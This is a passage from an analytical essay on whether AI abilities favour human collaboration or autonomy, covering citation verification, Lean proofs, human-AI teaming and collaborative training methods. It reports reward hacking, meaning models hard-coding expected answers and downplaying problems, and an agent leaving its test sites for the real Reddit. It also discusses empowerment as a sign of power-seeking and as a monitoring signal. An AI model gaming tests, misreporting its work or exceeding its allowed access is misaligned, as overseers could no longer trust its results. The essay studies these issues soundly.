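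A person who can't read all the agent's code has to judge it mostly by the tests it passed, and the agent was working to pass those tests. Tests the agent has never seen protect the person better, but somebody has to write them and keep them secret.

### Citations

A link to a source saves the reader a search, but not the work of reading. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, split that work into three questions about reports written by 14 models:

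1. Does the link work?
2. Is the page about the same subject as the claim?
3. Does the page support the claim?

Software answered the first question, and an AI judge answered the other two after people had reviewed some of its verdicts. For the leading models, over 94% of links worked and over 80% led to relevant pages, but the pages supported only 39% to 77% of the claims. The judge also failed claims that the page didn't mention, so the unsupported claims weren't necessarily false. When the limit on tool calls, such as searches, rose from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6.

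A reader who tries a few links will therefore usually find a real page on the right subject, and may wrongly conclude that the report is sound. Few readers will check every link. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) found that one of Google's research agents gave an average of 113 links per question. At two minutes each, checking them would take nearly four hours.

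An agent can open every link in a report before handing it over. Rao and colleagues gave three models a tool that tests whether a link works and whether an internet archive has any record of the page. The share of broken links in GPT-5.1's answers fell from 16.0% to 0.6%, and the other two models' shares also ended below 1%. A much smaller model used the tool but kept proposing links it had just flagged as fake.

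Checking whether a page supports a claim is harder to automate, but developers are working on it. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), a project on training research agents, uses one AI prompt to find factual sentences that lack a citation and another to judge whether the cited passage contains the key information. An orchestrator could run the same checks on a subagent's report before relying on it.

People and agents both gain from accurate citations. An agent can follow every citation, so it gains more than a person does from having many. Quoting the decisive sentence of the source beside the claim helps a person more, since they may then need only ten seconds of reading instead of two minutes of searching.

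### A certificate and an understanding

In November 2026, the startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI) announced a proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture. The theorem implies that a quantum computer can't answer yes-or-no questions about random data with exponentially fewer looks at the data than an ordinary computer needs. PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) reports that its research system, running an unreleased Anthropic model, had a complete proof on the third day, and that Lean accepted it.

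In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (2026), Scott Aaronson, who posed the conjecture with Andris Ambainis, gives two separate reasons for believing the proof: it has a Lean certificate, and human experts have gone through the argument and understood it. Aaronson hadn't yet understood it himself when he wrote this, so both reasons relied on his trusting someone or something else.

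The certificate is as useful to an AI as to a person. Either can use the theorem as a step in another proof without knowing why it is true. PSI didn't have to wait for outside experts before setting its system to work on related problems. During that work, the system improved the original result twice.

The experts gained an understanding of the proof that a certificate doesn't provide. Four researchers who had proved a special case in August read the full proof and wrote a shorter exposition. They could see which earlier ideas the proof extends and how it combines them, which may help them and their readers with other problems. An agent could use those ideas too, but for many mathematicians, understanding is the reason for doing mathematics.

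A computer can check a proof that people don't yet understand. The hundreds of AI-generated results that OpenAI released in October 2026 included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem about how hard it is to find approximate solutions. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, reported that the proof had a Lean certificate but that apparently no human had understood it. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the problem for much of her career, found the paper so badly written that she couldn't read it without AI help. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November came as 17.4 million lines of Lean, which would take more than six months to read at one line per second without a break. Aaronson expects mathematicians to need years to reconstruct the ideas for themselves.

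In *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), the mathematician Benjamin Friedman argues that people who only learn that a computer has accepted a theorem miss a chance to build intuition, even if the theorem is true. He believes results that Lean has verified, but calls that belief basically an appeal to authority. Mathematicians build intuition by trying to refute a claim and seeing why they can't. For example, someone who tries to picture a straight line crossing a circle at three points soon sees that two is the limit.

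People can also misunderstand what a theorem means even when a certificate shows that its proof is correct. Aaronson complains that a well-known computer scientist announced that the new proof had killed "quantum supremacy". The proof is correct, but it rules out only one kind of quantum advantage, which few experts expected to exist.

### Did the computer check the right statement?

The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* warns that Lean can verify a proof of a statement, but not that the statement is the one its author intended. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post for mathematicians who use Lean, illustrates this with Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem is that no three positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. Lean's natural numbers include 0, so a careless version that allows 0 is false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

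An error that makes a statement too easy to prove is more dangerous than one that makes it unprovable, which would soon come to light because nobody could prove the statement. *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Karazoupis, 2026) deliberately misstates Goldbach's conjecture, which holds that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. The misstated version uses a subtraction that gives 0 whenever the true answer would be negative. The primes 3 and 3 then count as a valid pair for every even number from 6 upwards, including 20, and all six proof checkers accepted the proof.

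Honest work can mislead in a similar way. According to the Xena post, about 38 of the 290 OpenAI papers that came with Lean code have code that doesn't state the main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did, but a hurried reader could easily assume so. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) adds that a Lean proof may differ from the written proof it accompanies. In that case the Lean proof supports the theorem but not the argument that people will read.

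People are therefore most needed for comparing the statement with what somebody meant, and good formats can make that job much shorter. With comparator, one of Lean's own tools, a trusted person writes the statement in a separate file. Anyone can then supply the proof, and the tool checks that it proves exactly that statement. The person has to read the statement and its definitions, however long the proof is.

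Those definitions can still be long. Axiom Math's AI system recently produced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups. The file with the statement draws on over 250,000 lines of code, of which about 5,600 contain the definitions that matter. The Xena post's author hadn't met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully. Shorter definitions, or a list of the twenty that are easiest to get wrong, would help human checkers a great deal but wouldn't help the kernel. This work also seems more neglected than finding proofs, which AI companies already fund heavily.

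### If agents take over the remaining checks

Critics can reply that AI will soon compare statements with intentions too. The Qwen Team's judge already does some of this by checking whether a task's instructions match its tests. Its F1 score for this was 81%, compared with 91% for deciding whether the instructions were clear. An agent could easily catch Karazoupis's false Goldbach statement by testing it on the number 20.

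Bastounis and colleagues argue that there is a limit in principle. They prove that resolving the ambiguities of written mathematics is harder than any computational problem, including the unsolvable one of predicting whether a program will ever stop. But the result is about resolving every possible case, which people can't do either, so it gives no reason to expect a mathematician to outperform an AI on an ordinary paper.

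A better reason to keep people involved is that AI checkers tend to make the same mistakes. Iyengar found that a third of the wrong answers on one mathematics benchmark fooled at least six of eight AI judges, so adding more judges wouldn't have caught them. People can look for such shared errors without checking everything. If 5% of an AI's formal statements were wrong (an invented figure), someone who carefully checked 50 at random would have a 92% chance of finding at least one error.

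Another problem is that people often don't know exactly what they want until they see something they don't want. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) report that Claude Opus 5.5 translated a piece of Anthropic's software into formal models and produced 16 sets of bug fixes from a couple of short prompts. They consider this excellent for finding bugs, but say that as proofs become easier to produce, the hard part becomes specifying what the software should do. An AI could help by showing its user a few revealing cases, such as what a payment program does when a customer cancels halfway through a refund. The user can judge such a case in seconds, even if they couldn't write the specification.

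Even human checking would help make agents more autonomous. The Qwen Team calls users the most faithful verifiers and used their feedback on real work to train its coding model, which gained 13.3 percentage points on one private benchmark.

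## Can an AI get better with people without getting stronger alone?

Agents can also make some use of asking, explaining, teaching and checking. If an AI became a better partner while performing no better alone, that would be stronger evidence that a capability helps people more than it helps agents. Experiments with a cooking game and chess come close to this, and Thinking Machines Lab is trying something similar for ordinary work.

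### Cooking with a partner

Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) used a simplified version of the video game Overcooked in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*. Two players share a small kitchen, put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook and serve it. Both earn the same points for each soup.

Developers often train game-playing AIs by self-play, in which an AI practises with copies of itself. Carroll and colleagues expected this to work worse for cooperation than for competition, because an AI that expects perfect play benefits from an opponent's mistakes but suffers from a partner's.

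Researchers compared self-play agents with an agent that had practised with a model of human play, a network trained to imitate recorded games between people. The self-play agents scored very well with copies of themselves and much worse with a separate imitation of a human player. When 60 people played with the agents in five kitchens, the agent that had practised with the human model scored higher than the self-play agents in three kitchens and about the same as the best of them in the other two.

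The self-play agents had rigid habits. In one kitchen they used only one of the two pots, and stood waiting for its soup while the person filled the other. In a ring-shaped kitchen they usually moved as if everyone would walk the same way round, and kept colliding with people until the people gave way. People learned to work around some of these habits, which may be why the difference was smaller with real people than in simulation.

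This may not be an ability specific to human partners, although it looks like one. Carroll and colleagues noted that each agent had trained in a single kitchen, and that an agent trained in many might have to learn more general ways of cooperating, which would also work with people. *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (2025) supports this explanation. Its agents trained only by self-play, but in many environments, and they cooperated successfully with unfamiliar partners, including people. Training in many environments can therefore teach at least some of what had seemed to require human data, as the argument from general ability predicts.

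Broad training doesn't teach an agent what a particular person wants, though. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a player who dislikes onions and picks up only tomatoes in a kitchen that has both. An agent trained with a varied pool of AI partners spoiled the player's tomato soups by adding onions. The partners in the pool scored points in different ways, but none had a preference that lowered the score.

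Making an AI better at working with people also doesn't give anyone a reason to keep the human partner. Even an agent that had trained with the exact human model it was tested with scored lower than a pair of self-play agents, because the simulated human made mistakes. Replacing the person with a second AI would usually raise the score.

### A weaker chess engine that makes a better partner

Chess separates playing well from partnering well more clearly. *Designing Skill-Compatible AI* (Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues, 2024) used Leela, an open-source engine modelled on AlphaZero, and Maia, an engine that imitates human players. This Maia played at about the 20th percentile of players on the chess website Lichess. Each side had a strong engine and a copy of Maia, and a coin toss before every move decided which of them would play. The partners couldn't consult each other, so an otherwise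 strong move was a bad choice if it left Maia in a position it couldn't handle.

The researchers built three partner engines. The most successful in this game considered each possible result of the next two coin tosses, predicted what the players would do, and chose the move with the best average chance of winning. With Maia as its partner, it scored 66.5% against the team of Leela and Maia, counting a draw as half a win. In ordinary chess, it scored only 14% against Leela.

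In another game, the strong engine chose which type of piece to move and Maia chose the move. A different partner engine did best in this game. Its team scored about 60% against Leela's team, though the engine itself scored 0.5% against Leela in ordinary chess.

Hamade and colleagues also measured how much each move reduced a team's chance of winning. In the coin-toss game, the best partner engine lost an average of 1.37 percentage points per move, slightly more than Leela's 1.16. But the Maia on its team lost 3.37 points per move, compared with 4.21 for the Maia on Leela's team. Maia's improvement was four times as large as the engine's extra loss. A second copy of Maia in the strong engine's place didn't have this advantage, so sharing Maia's weaknesses isn't enough to produce it.

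These engines were weaker than Leela on their own but made the pair stronger than Leela did, as the comparative claim requires. But the best partner engine used a strong engine to estimate the chances of winning, so anyone who can run it can also run a strong engine by itself. The partner engine also gained some of its advantage by setting traps for the opposing Maia. An AI that can predict a weak player's mistakes can use that knowledge to help or exploit the player.

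The weak players were also engines, not people. When Hamade and colleagues replaced Maia with imitations of 23 individual Lichess players, the best engine's median score fell to 53.3%. Engines built to partner with Maia lost when paired with another engine of similar strength but very different style. The skill seems to depend on the partner's style as well as its strength.

The closest equivalent among language models is probably the tutor that became better at helping an AI-simulated student but solved slightly fewer math problems itself.

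### Thinking Machines Lab

Thinking Machines' *Interaction Models* (May 2026) describes a language model built for live work with people. With most AI models, the user and the model take turns, and the model takes in nothing new until it has finished its answer. Every 200 milliseconds, the new model can take in sound, video or text and produce speech, text or silence. It can therefore translate while somebody is still talking, or interrupt when it sees a mistake. The software engineer Sean Goedecke points out that earlier audio models, such as Moshi, already switched between listening and speaking in this way.

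A model that has to respond this quickly has little time to reason, so it sends harder questions, along with the whole conversation, to a slower background model that can reason for longer and use tools. As results arrive, the fast model works them into the conversation at a suitable moment.

The company compared its model with several commercial ones. The conversation score below covers situations such as interruptions and background speech, and the instruction score covers reasoning and following spoken instructions over several turns.

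| Model | Delay before replying | Conversation score | Instruction score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines' model | 0.40 s | 77.8 | 43.4% |
| GPT-realtime-2.0, minimal reasoning | 1.18 s | 46.8 | 37.6% |
| GPT-realtime-2.0, extra-high reasoning | 1.63 s | 47.8 | 48.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, minimal reasoning | 0.57 s | 54.3 | 26.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, high reasoning | 0.94 s | 45.5 | 36.1% |

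More reasoning raised both rivals' instruction scores by about 10 points, but it raised GPT's conversation score by only 1 point and lowered Gemini's by about 9. On these tests, handling a live conversation is a different ability from working out a good answer. Thinking Machines also tried tasks such as counting a person's push-ups aloud, and reports that the other models stayed silent or answered wrongly.

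However, Thinking Machines chose the tests, and the conversation test uses recorded speech. None of these results shows that people get more done with the model. The model also trailed some rivals in other areas, including answering questions about live video and following written instructions. The company's larger models are too slow for live conversation, so for now a developer has to give up some intelligence to get speed.

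In July, Thinking Machines' *The Future Worth Building Is Human* (2026) argued against building AI mainly for autonomy. The company accepts that AI can advance quickly without people in chess and mathematics, where the goal is easy to state and the rules are fully known. But a chef or a shopkeeper relies on knowledge that is local, hard to write down and constantly changing. The company therefore thinks the length of the software tasks a model can complete alone is the wrong target for AI development.

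The statement favors automating whatever machines do reliably. It also says that a good collaborator learns what people want and gradually earns the right to act for them. An AI that had earned this right would be hard to distinguish from an autonomous agent.

Five days later the company released a general model whose weights anyone can download. Thinking Machines' *Inkling* (2026) explains that the model's training included agentic tasks and several kinds of agent software, with varied tools so that it wouldn't depend on particular ones. In a ranking based on blind comparisons of web apps built by AI agents, Inkling scored 1257, level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind the leader, Claude Sonnet 5, which scored 1333. In a demonstration, Inkling fine-tuned itself to avoid the letter "e". It generated the training data, ran the training and loaded the new weights.

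Thinking Machines sees no contradiction here. Constantin (2026), in *Thinking Machines Inkling*, connects the model to the July statement's call for many different AIs, shaped by the people who use them. People need a strong model to customise, and the company sells Tinker, a tool for customising models. But customers can also use Tinker to automate work. Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)* describes how Mantic, a customer, used it to train models for automated forecasting. Those forecasts could inform an agent's decisions as well as a person's.

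The company's publications therefore give critics a good deal of support. The company calls agentic intelligence "also an essential capability" and says that the training that makes a model smarter also makes it a better collaborator. This is close to Greenblatt's argument that general progress transfers to both kinds of capability. The July statement also quotes the mathematician John von Neumann's warning that "it is never possible to separate the lions from the lambs", though it applies the warning to the power to customise models.

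Supporters can point to the two-part design, in which better timing in the fast model would make conversations easier without making the background model better at writing code. The test results also suggest that companies with strong general models had not acquired this skill automatically. The abilities may well be separable even though the company wants both. But its choices cast doubt on the counterfactual claim, because a company that pays for better interaction may not spend any less on agents. humans&, another startup that wants to build AI around people, may face the same commercial pressures.

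### Could an agent use these abilities alone?

Replying within half a second matters in human conversation, because a longer pause can make two people start talking at once. Two AIs exchanging text don't have this problem, so an agent would benefit from good timing mainly when dealing with people, such as when booking a repair or running a telephone scam. But the same model also learns to react to what it sees, and software that can count push-ups could probably learn to count boxes on a conveyor belt with nobody present. Conversational timing is therefore much more specific to people than continuous perception is.

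An AI partner also has to allow for people's limited attention and memory. Inkling can take in up to a million tokens at once, or roughly 750,000 English words, which would take 50 hours to read at 250 words a minute. A useful two-minute briefing therefore has to leave out nearly everything. Thinking Machines Lab has asked researchers for ways to keep people informed during an agent's long task and let them redirect the agent as it works. An agent working alone doesn't need to brief people or let them redirect it, though a company might trust its agents with longer jobs if people could steer them more easily.

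But agent teams do have weaker members. An orchestrator may give parts of a job to small, cheap models, and it needs to leave them work they can handle, as the chess engines did for Maia. A developer could use Hamade and colleagues' methods to train the orchestrator. However, the engines failed with partners whose style was unfamiliar, which suggests that an AI that had learned what confuses people would still have to learn what confuses small models.

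Drawing out local knowledge is much more useful to agents. If an AI can get a chef to explain how to tell when a sauce is ready, it can write down the answer and pass it to a kitchen robot. Whether it still needs the chef depends on how quickly the knowledge goes out of date. Suppose, to use invented figures, that 2% of what a chef knows becomes useless each month. After a year, 78% of the AI's notes would still be good. If 20% became useless each month, only 7% would still be good, and the AI would have to keep going back to the chef.

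Thinking Machines is betting on the second kind of knowledge. Its statement cites Toyota, which brought expert craftsmen back to its production line in 2014 so that people would keep developing the skills needed to teach the machines. That is a good reason to keep people in the work, but an AI's skill at learning from them still makes it better at the job.

### When the pair does worse than the AI

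People will probably keep using AI partners as long as they get better results with them. A company choosing between a human-AI pair and an agent will also ask whether the pair does better than the AI alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined the results of 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. They expressed differences in performance in standard deviations.

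| Comparison | Average difference |
|---|---|
| Pair against the person alone | +0.64 |
| Pair against whichever was better alone | −0.23 |
| The same, where the person was better alone | +0.46 |
| The same, where the AI was better alone | −0.54 |

AI usually helped people, but on average a person using AI did worse than the better of the two alone. The results depended heavily on whether the person or the AI was better at the task. In one experiment, people identified birds correctly 81% of the time and the AI 73%, while people using the AI reached 90%. When the task was to spot fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and people using the AI 69%.

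People made the final decision in over 95% of the systems. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task than the AI are also better at judging when to trust it. The fake-review example fits this idea, since people who can hardly recognise a fake are unlikely to know when the AI has missed one.

Displaying the AI's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference on average. Confidence fitted to a person's own beliefs might still help, but few developers had tried it. The type of task mattered more. Pairs lost 0.27 when choosing between fixed options and gained 0.19 when creating something, such as a text or an image, though the gain could have been due to chance. Only three experiments divided a task in advance so that each member did what it was best at. Their average was also positive, but far too uncertain to rely on.

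These experiments are old by the standards of AI, and they exclude tasks that neither the person nor the AI could do alone, where a partnership might be most valuable. But if the same pattern holds today, the pair will do worse than the AI alone on more and more tasks as AI overtakes people.

### A threshold that depends on human error

*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) uses a mathematical model to explain how a person's help can become a hindrance. In the model, a person and an AI each estimate an unknown quantity by averaging their clues, some of which they share. The person then combines the two estimates, knowing how reliable each one is but wrongly treating them as independent. A doctor might make this mistake by taking an AI's warning as confirmation of a worrying scan when the AI based its warning on the same scan.

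Precision here means the amount of information in a set of clues, so higher precision gives a smaller error. If P is the precision of what everyone knows beforehand, H that of the person's clues and A that of the AI's, the average squared errors are:

- person alone: 1 / (P + H)
- AI alone: 1 / (P + A)
- pair: 1 / T + 2λA / T², where T = P + H + A

λ is the share of the AI's clues that the person already has. The second term in the pair's error is the cost of this overlap. In the invented example below, the person has four clues, P and H are both 1, and λ is a quarter.

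| AI's clues (shared with the person) | Person alone | AI alone | Pair that double-counts | Pair that combines perfectly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (1) | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.389 | 0.385 |
| 8 (2) | 0.500 | 0.333 | 0.313 | 0.304 |
| 12 (3) | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.260 | 0.245 |
| 16 (4) | 0.500 | 0.200 | 0.222 | 0.200 |

The pair that double-counts becomes less accurate than the AI alone once the AI has more than about ten clues. A larger overlap lowers that number, and if more than half of the AI's clues are shared, a weak AI makes the person less accurate. For example, an AI with two clues, both already known to the person, would raise the person's error from 0.500 to 0.560.

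Amin and colleagues conclude that if AI keeps improving and people don't get better at using it, AI alone will eventually outperform a person working with AI. This result depends entirely on the assumption that people make errors when combining the estimates. If a person combined them perfectly, the pair would outperform the AI alone for as long as the person had useful information that the AI lacked. The model also leaves out other reasons to involve people, such as their authority over the decision, and other mistakes they might make, such as ignoring good advice.

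The researchers suggest teaching people to notice shared evidence, and training AI to predict what people miss. Suppose the AI with 12 clues based its report only on the nine that the person lacked. By the researchers' formula, the pair's error would fall from 0.260 to 0.235, because the person would no longer count anything twice. That is better than the AI's own 0.250, although the new report by itself would have an error of 0.308. This is a plausible example of an ability that helps the pair without helping the AI alone, but the AI would need to know which clues the person had, and nobody has yet shown that it works with real people.

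Even this would keep the pair ahead only while the person knew something the AI didn't. With 16 clues, the AI has all four of the person's, so even perfect combination adds nothing. Amin and colleagues expect the overlap to stay fairly stable while an AI draws on the same sources, but to change if it gains new ones, such as sensors. An AI that watches and listens to people as they work is gaining such a source. Close collaboration may eliminate the advantage that made people worth collaborating with if their knowledge changes slowly. The pair could stay ahead for much longer if that knowledge changes quickly, provided that people still do enough of the work to keep learning from it.

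## Can the choice of training environments favour assistance over autonomy?

Developers choose the environments in which a model practises. Even if autonomous agents can use every skill of a good assistant, this choice might affect which skills a model learns best and when it uses them.

### Two environments for the same task

Suppose a shop owner asks for a program that removes duplicate customers from a mailing list. The owner wants to merge entries with the same email address and keep those that share only a name, but doesn't say so.

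A developer could turn this task into a solo environment, where the model gets the request, the shop's files and a terminal, and earns a reward if its program passes a set of tests. The developer could also build a shared environment, where the owner or a user simulator takes part. The model then earns a reward if the owner ends up with the right program, minus a penalty for the time the owner spent.

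| Behaviour | Solo environment | Shared environment |
|---|---|---|
| Writing code that works | Rewarded | Rewarded |
| Working out the rule from the shop's files | Rewarded | Rewarded, because it saves the owner's time |
| Asking what counts as a duplicate | Wastes a step, because nobody can answer | Rewarded if the answer improves the program |
| Explaining the finished program | No effect | Rewarded if it helps the owner spot a mistake |
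| Writing code that fits only the tests | Rewarded unless a check catches it | Penalised if the owner tries the program on new data |

According to Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, current models routinely write the expected answers into their code and downplay problems to score well.

The shared environment still trains much of what an agent needs, because shared and solo environments both reward working code and good guesses. They differ most in how they reward questions and explanations. A model that practises only in solo environments will tend to stop asking questions.

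Developers can also combine the two kinds of reward. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* describes a coding agent whose reward adds a score for passing tests to a score from a reward model, an AI that judges outputs. If the reward model were trained on people's reports of which sessions helped them, its score could favour assistance.

### Rewarding the rest of the conversation

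Human ratings of single replies can discourage questions too, because a question usually looks less helpful than an answer. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, instead rewarded each reply for how the conversation went afterwards:

1. The model writes a possible reply to the conversation so far.
2. A user simulator, GPT-4o-mini with a hidden goal, continues the conversation with the model for a few turns. The researchers repeat this to get several possible continuations.
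3. They score each resulting conversation.
4. The average score becomes the reward for the original reply, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely.

The score for a conversation is

task result − min(λ × tokens, 1) + engagement

The task result might be whether the final code passes its tests. λ sets the penalty for text the user has to read or write, and engagement is a rating from 0 to 1 given by another AI.

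In one example, the simulated user wanted a function that splits a text file into words. An ordinary model immediately wrote one that also made every letter lowercase and removed common words, which the user hadn't requested. The user objected, but the final version was still wrong. The CollabLLM model asked about the user's preferences and then wrote a function that passed every test.

An AI judge that saw only the first replies rated the immediate code higher. Both replies scored zero on the task alone, since one contained a wrong program and the other no program yet. The reward that included the next two or three turns was much higher for the questions.

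Wu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024. They compared the trained model with the original, both with and without instructions to ask questions.

| | Untrained | Untrained, told to ask | CollabLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the intended document (BLEU) | 32.2 | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| Coding pass rate | 9.3% | 11.0% | 13.0% |
| Maths problems solved | 11.0% | 12.5% | 16.5% |

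The instruction alone produced between about a quarter and three-fifths of the improvement, so part of the training's effect was to get the model to use an ability it already had.

In the same study, 201 people each wrote a blog post, a story or a personal statement with one of the three assistants. Those who used CollabLLM were 17.6% more satisfied than those who used the untrained model and finished 10.4% sooner. They rated their documents 8.5 out of 10 on average, though people may overrate work they enjoyed producing. The most common complaint about the untrained model was that it was too deferential rather than too pushy. One participant wrote that it "just agreed with me on pretty much everything".

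### Leaving the real choices to the person

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) presents Empower, a method meant to improve the help an assistant gives without asking questions. Coding assistants often suggest a long block of code that starts well but then relies on a wrong assumption, which the programmer has to find and undo. Empower trains an assistant to write the predictable part and then stop.

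They take a finished program and cut it at a random point. A language model then estimates how likely the rest of the program was, one token at a time. The assistant learns to write the next i tokens, where i is the largest number for which

−log₂ P(next i tokens | program so far) < η

This selects the longest continuation whose total probability is above 2^(−η). With η at 0.32, the threshold is about 80%. Suppose a programmer has typed "for name in", and the finished program continues as follows (the probabilities are invented):

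| Next piece | Its own probability | Total probability |
|---|---|---|
| names | 97% | 97% |
| : | 98% | 95% |
| new line and indent | 99% | 94% |
| print | 40% | 38% |

The assistant learns to stop before "print", because the programmer might equally want to count the names or send each person an email.

The method takes its name from empowerment, a measure of how much an actor's choices influence what happens later. Ellis and colleagues define a person's empowerment as the mutual information between their next action and the future state, given the present state. If a programmer is equally likely to choose any of four options that each lead to a different program, the choice carries two bits. Typing a colon that has to come next carries almost none. An assistant that types the colon gets the programmer to the next real choice sooner.

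Predictability is only a rough guide to this. It sets an upper limit on empowerment, since an action that everyone could foresee can't carry much information. But an unpredictable action may not matter, as with a variable's name, which is often hard to guess but makes no difference to what the program does. A predictable line can also contain a decision that the programmer ought to reconsider, such as storing passwords the way most old programs did.

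In simulations, one AI played the programmer and another the assistant. The table shows how often the finished program passed all its tests, with the best of the other methods for comparison.

| Assistant | Gemma 27B as programmer: Empower | Best alternative | Llama 70B as programmer: Empower | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17.6% | 7.0% | 28.2% | 17.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 17.8% | 10.1% | 21.8% | 19.8% |
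| Qwen3 14B | 17.0% | 10.1% | 24.9% | 17.4% |

Empower came first each time, though the margin for Qwen3 8B with the Llama programmer is small enough to be chance.

Eighteen people then worked on a Python problem, first without help and then with two assistants in random order, Empower and an untrained model limited to 20 tokens per suggestion. Fourteen of the 18 said they would rather use Empower. Participants accepted 8.1% of Empower's suggestions and 6.2% of the other assistant's, and later deleted less of what they had accepted from Empower.

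Empower also made far fewer suggestions, about 208 per person compared with 333. That works out to roughly 17 accepted suggestions per person for Empower and 21 for the other assistant, so people preferred the assistant that did less of their work. However, the study used a looser setting (η = 4), which lets the total probability fall to about 6%, so Empower was finishing some text that was far from obvious. The study also can't show whether people solved more problems, because each person attempted the same problem three times.

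### When the best score needs no person

Both teams count human effort as a cost, which seems considerate. But it has an awkward consequence. Ellis and colleagues measure good assistance by giving a wrong program zero and a correct one

0.999^(0.1 × tokens read + 0.5 × tokens written)

where the tokens are those the person reads and writes. Suppose someone writes a correct 600-token program alone. The score is 0.74. If they instead read 500 tokens of suggestions and write 200 tokens themselves, it rises to 0.86. If an agent writes the whole program correctly and the person doesn't read or write anything, the score is 1.

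CollabLLM's token penalty also discourages the model from involving the user. Its engagement score encourages involvement, but an AI judge might reward conversation that the user doesn't need. So the better the model gets at guessing what the user wants, the more a shared environment favours leaving the user out.

Ellis and colleagues didn't train on their effort measure, and the Empower rule doesn't count effort. But the rule has a similar weakness, because a better predictor can predict more of the program and so leaves less for the person to write. Ellis and colleagues suggest extending the rule to agents that recognise when a person's next action is predictable and take it for them. People probably want that for a routine click, but over a whole job it would look a lot like autonomy.

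To avoid this, a developer could reward something that an agent can't supply by finishing the job itself, such as what people can do afterwards without help. The tutor trained on a simulated student's later answers was rewarded in roughly this way. The developer could also require the person's approval for some decisions, even when those decisions are predictable.

### The same measure applied to the agent

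Researchers can calculate empowerment for an AI as easily as for a person. In *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2026) trained small networks to predict what an agent would observe later, with and without the action it had just taken as an input. The more the action improves the prediction, the more control the agent has over its surroundings.

Four models attempted tasks on imitations of real websites. On three of the four kinds of site, models with more empowerment also completed tasks better, with rank correlations between 0.83 and 0.94. Shopping sites showed no such relationship, perhaps because reasoning about prices was harder than navigating the site. Across all the sites together, the correlation was only 0.39.

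The exceptions show that control isn't the same as competence. One model scored well partly because it went to the real Reddit in 40% of its attempts at Reddit tasks. In a shop customer service test, the weakest model had the most empowerment because its many different invalid requests produced many different error messages.

In another test, an agent had to find login details on a hidden page before it could manage an online shop. Its estimated empowerment averaged 0.27 bits when it typed valid details and about −0.09 bits when it typed invalid ones. (True empowerment can't be negative, but the estimate can.) A monitor could use such jumps to detect when an agent gains access to something important, and a developer could also reward the agent for them.

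Ellis and colleagues acknowledge that training an assistant to empower itself would produce a power-seeking agent, though they don't think their own method carries this risk. Critics could call this a clear example of a technique that serves people or agents depending on whose actions the developer puts into the formula. But the technique came from work on single agents, which researchers had been training with empowerment for years, so agent developers learned little from seeing it applied to people.

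### Practising with a simulated user

A model that learns to help a user simulator has learned to help another AI. If it can draw out GPT-4o-mini's hidden goal, it can probably draw out an orchestrator's too. Researchers would need to test separately whether it can do the same with people. In Ellis and colleagues' experiments, even the programs used as training data came from Gemma rather than human programmers.

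One of Wu and colleagues' assistants did better with simulated users than with real ones. In simulated document writing, telling the untrained model to ask questions shortened conversations by about 12%. Real people took about 6% longer with that assistant than with the same model without the instruction, a figure inferred from how much time CollabLLM saved compared with each. One person said the assistant kept asking the same questions. A simulated user doesn't get annoyed by redundant questions and can answer them in a few tokens.

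Acceptance rates differed even more. The simulated programmers accepted 32% or 67% of the Llama assistant's Empower suggestions, depending on which AI played the programmer, while people accepted 8%. Much of this gap comes from the set-up, because the simulated programmers had to consider every suggestion and were told to accept anything correct and useful, while people could ignore suggestions and keep typing. People often ignore assistants in real use, though, so the simulation left out a common behaviour.

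In both studies the trained assistant still did best with people, so simulators seem good enough to improve an assistant, though they are a poor guide to how much people will benefit. Carroll and colleagues' cooking agents cooperated better with people when they had practised with a model of recorded human play. A developer could similarly fit a user simulator to records of real users, including the moments when they lose patience. Such records would be much more useful for training an assistant than for training an agent that works on an isolated computer.

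### How long a trained habit lasts

If a shared environment mostly teaches a model to use skills it already has, another developer might undo the effect with a little more training, though evidence from a related kind of training is more encouraging.

In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) rewarded an OpenAI model for traits such as honesty and openness to correction in realistic conversations. The conversations made up 5% of the training mix, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI新论文* (2026), a Chinese news report on the research. A comparison model had the same amount of ordinary training without these conversations.

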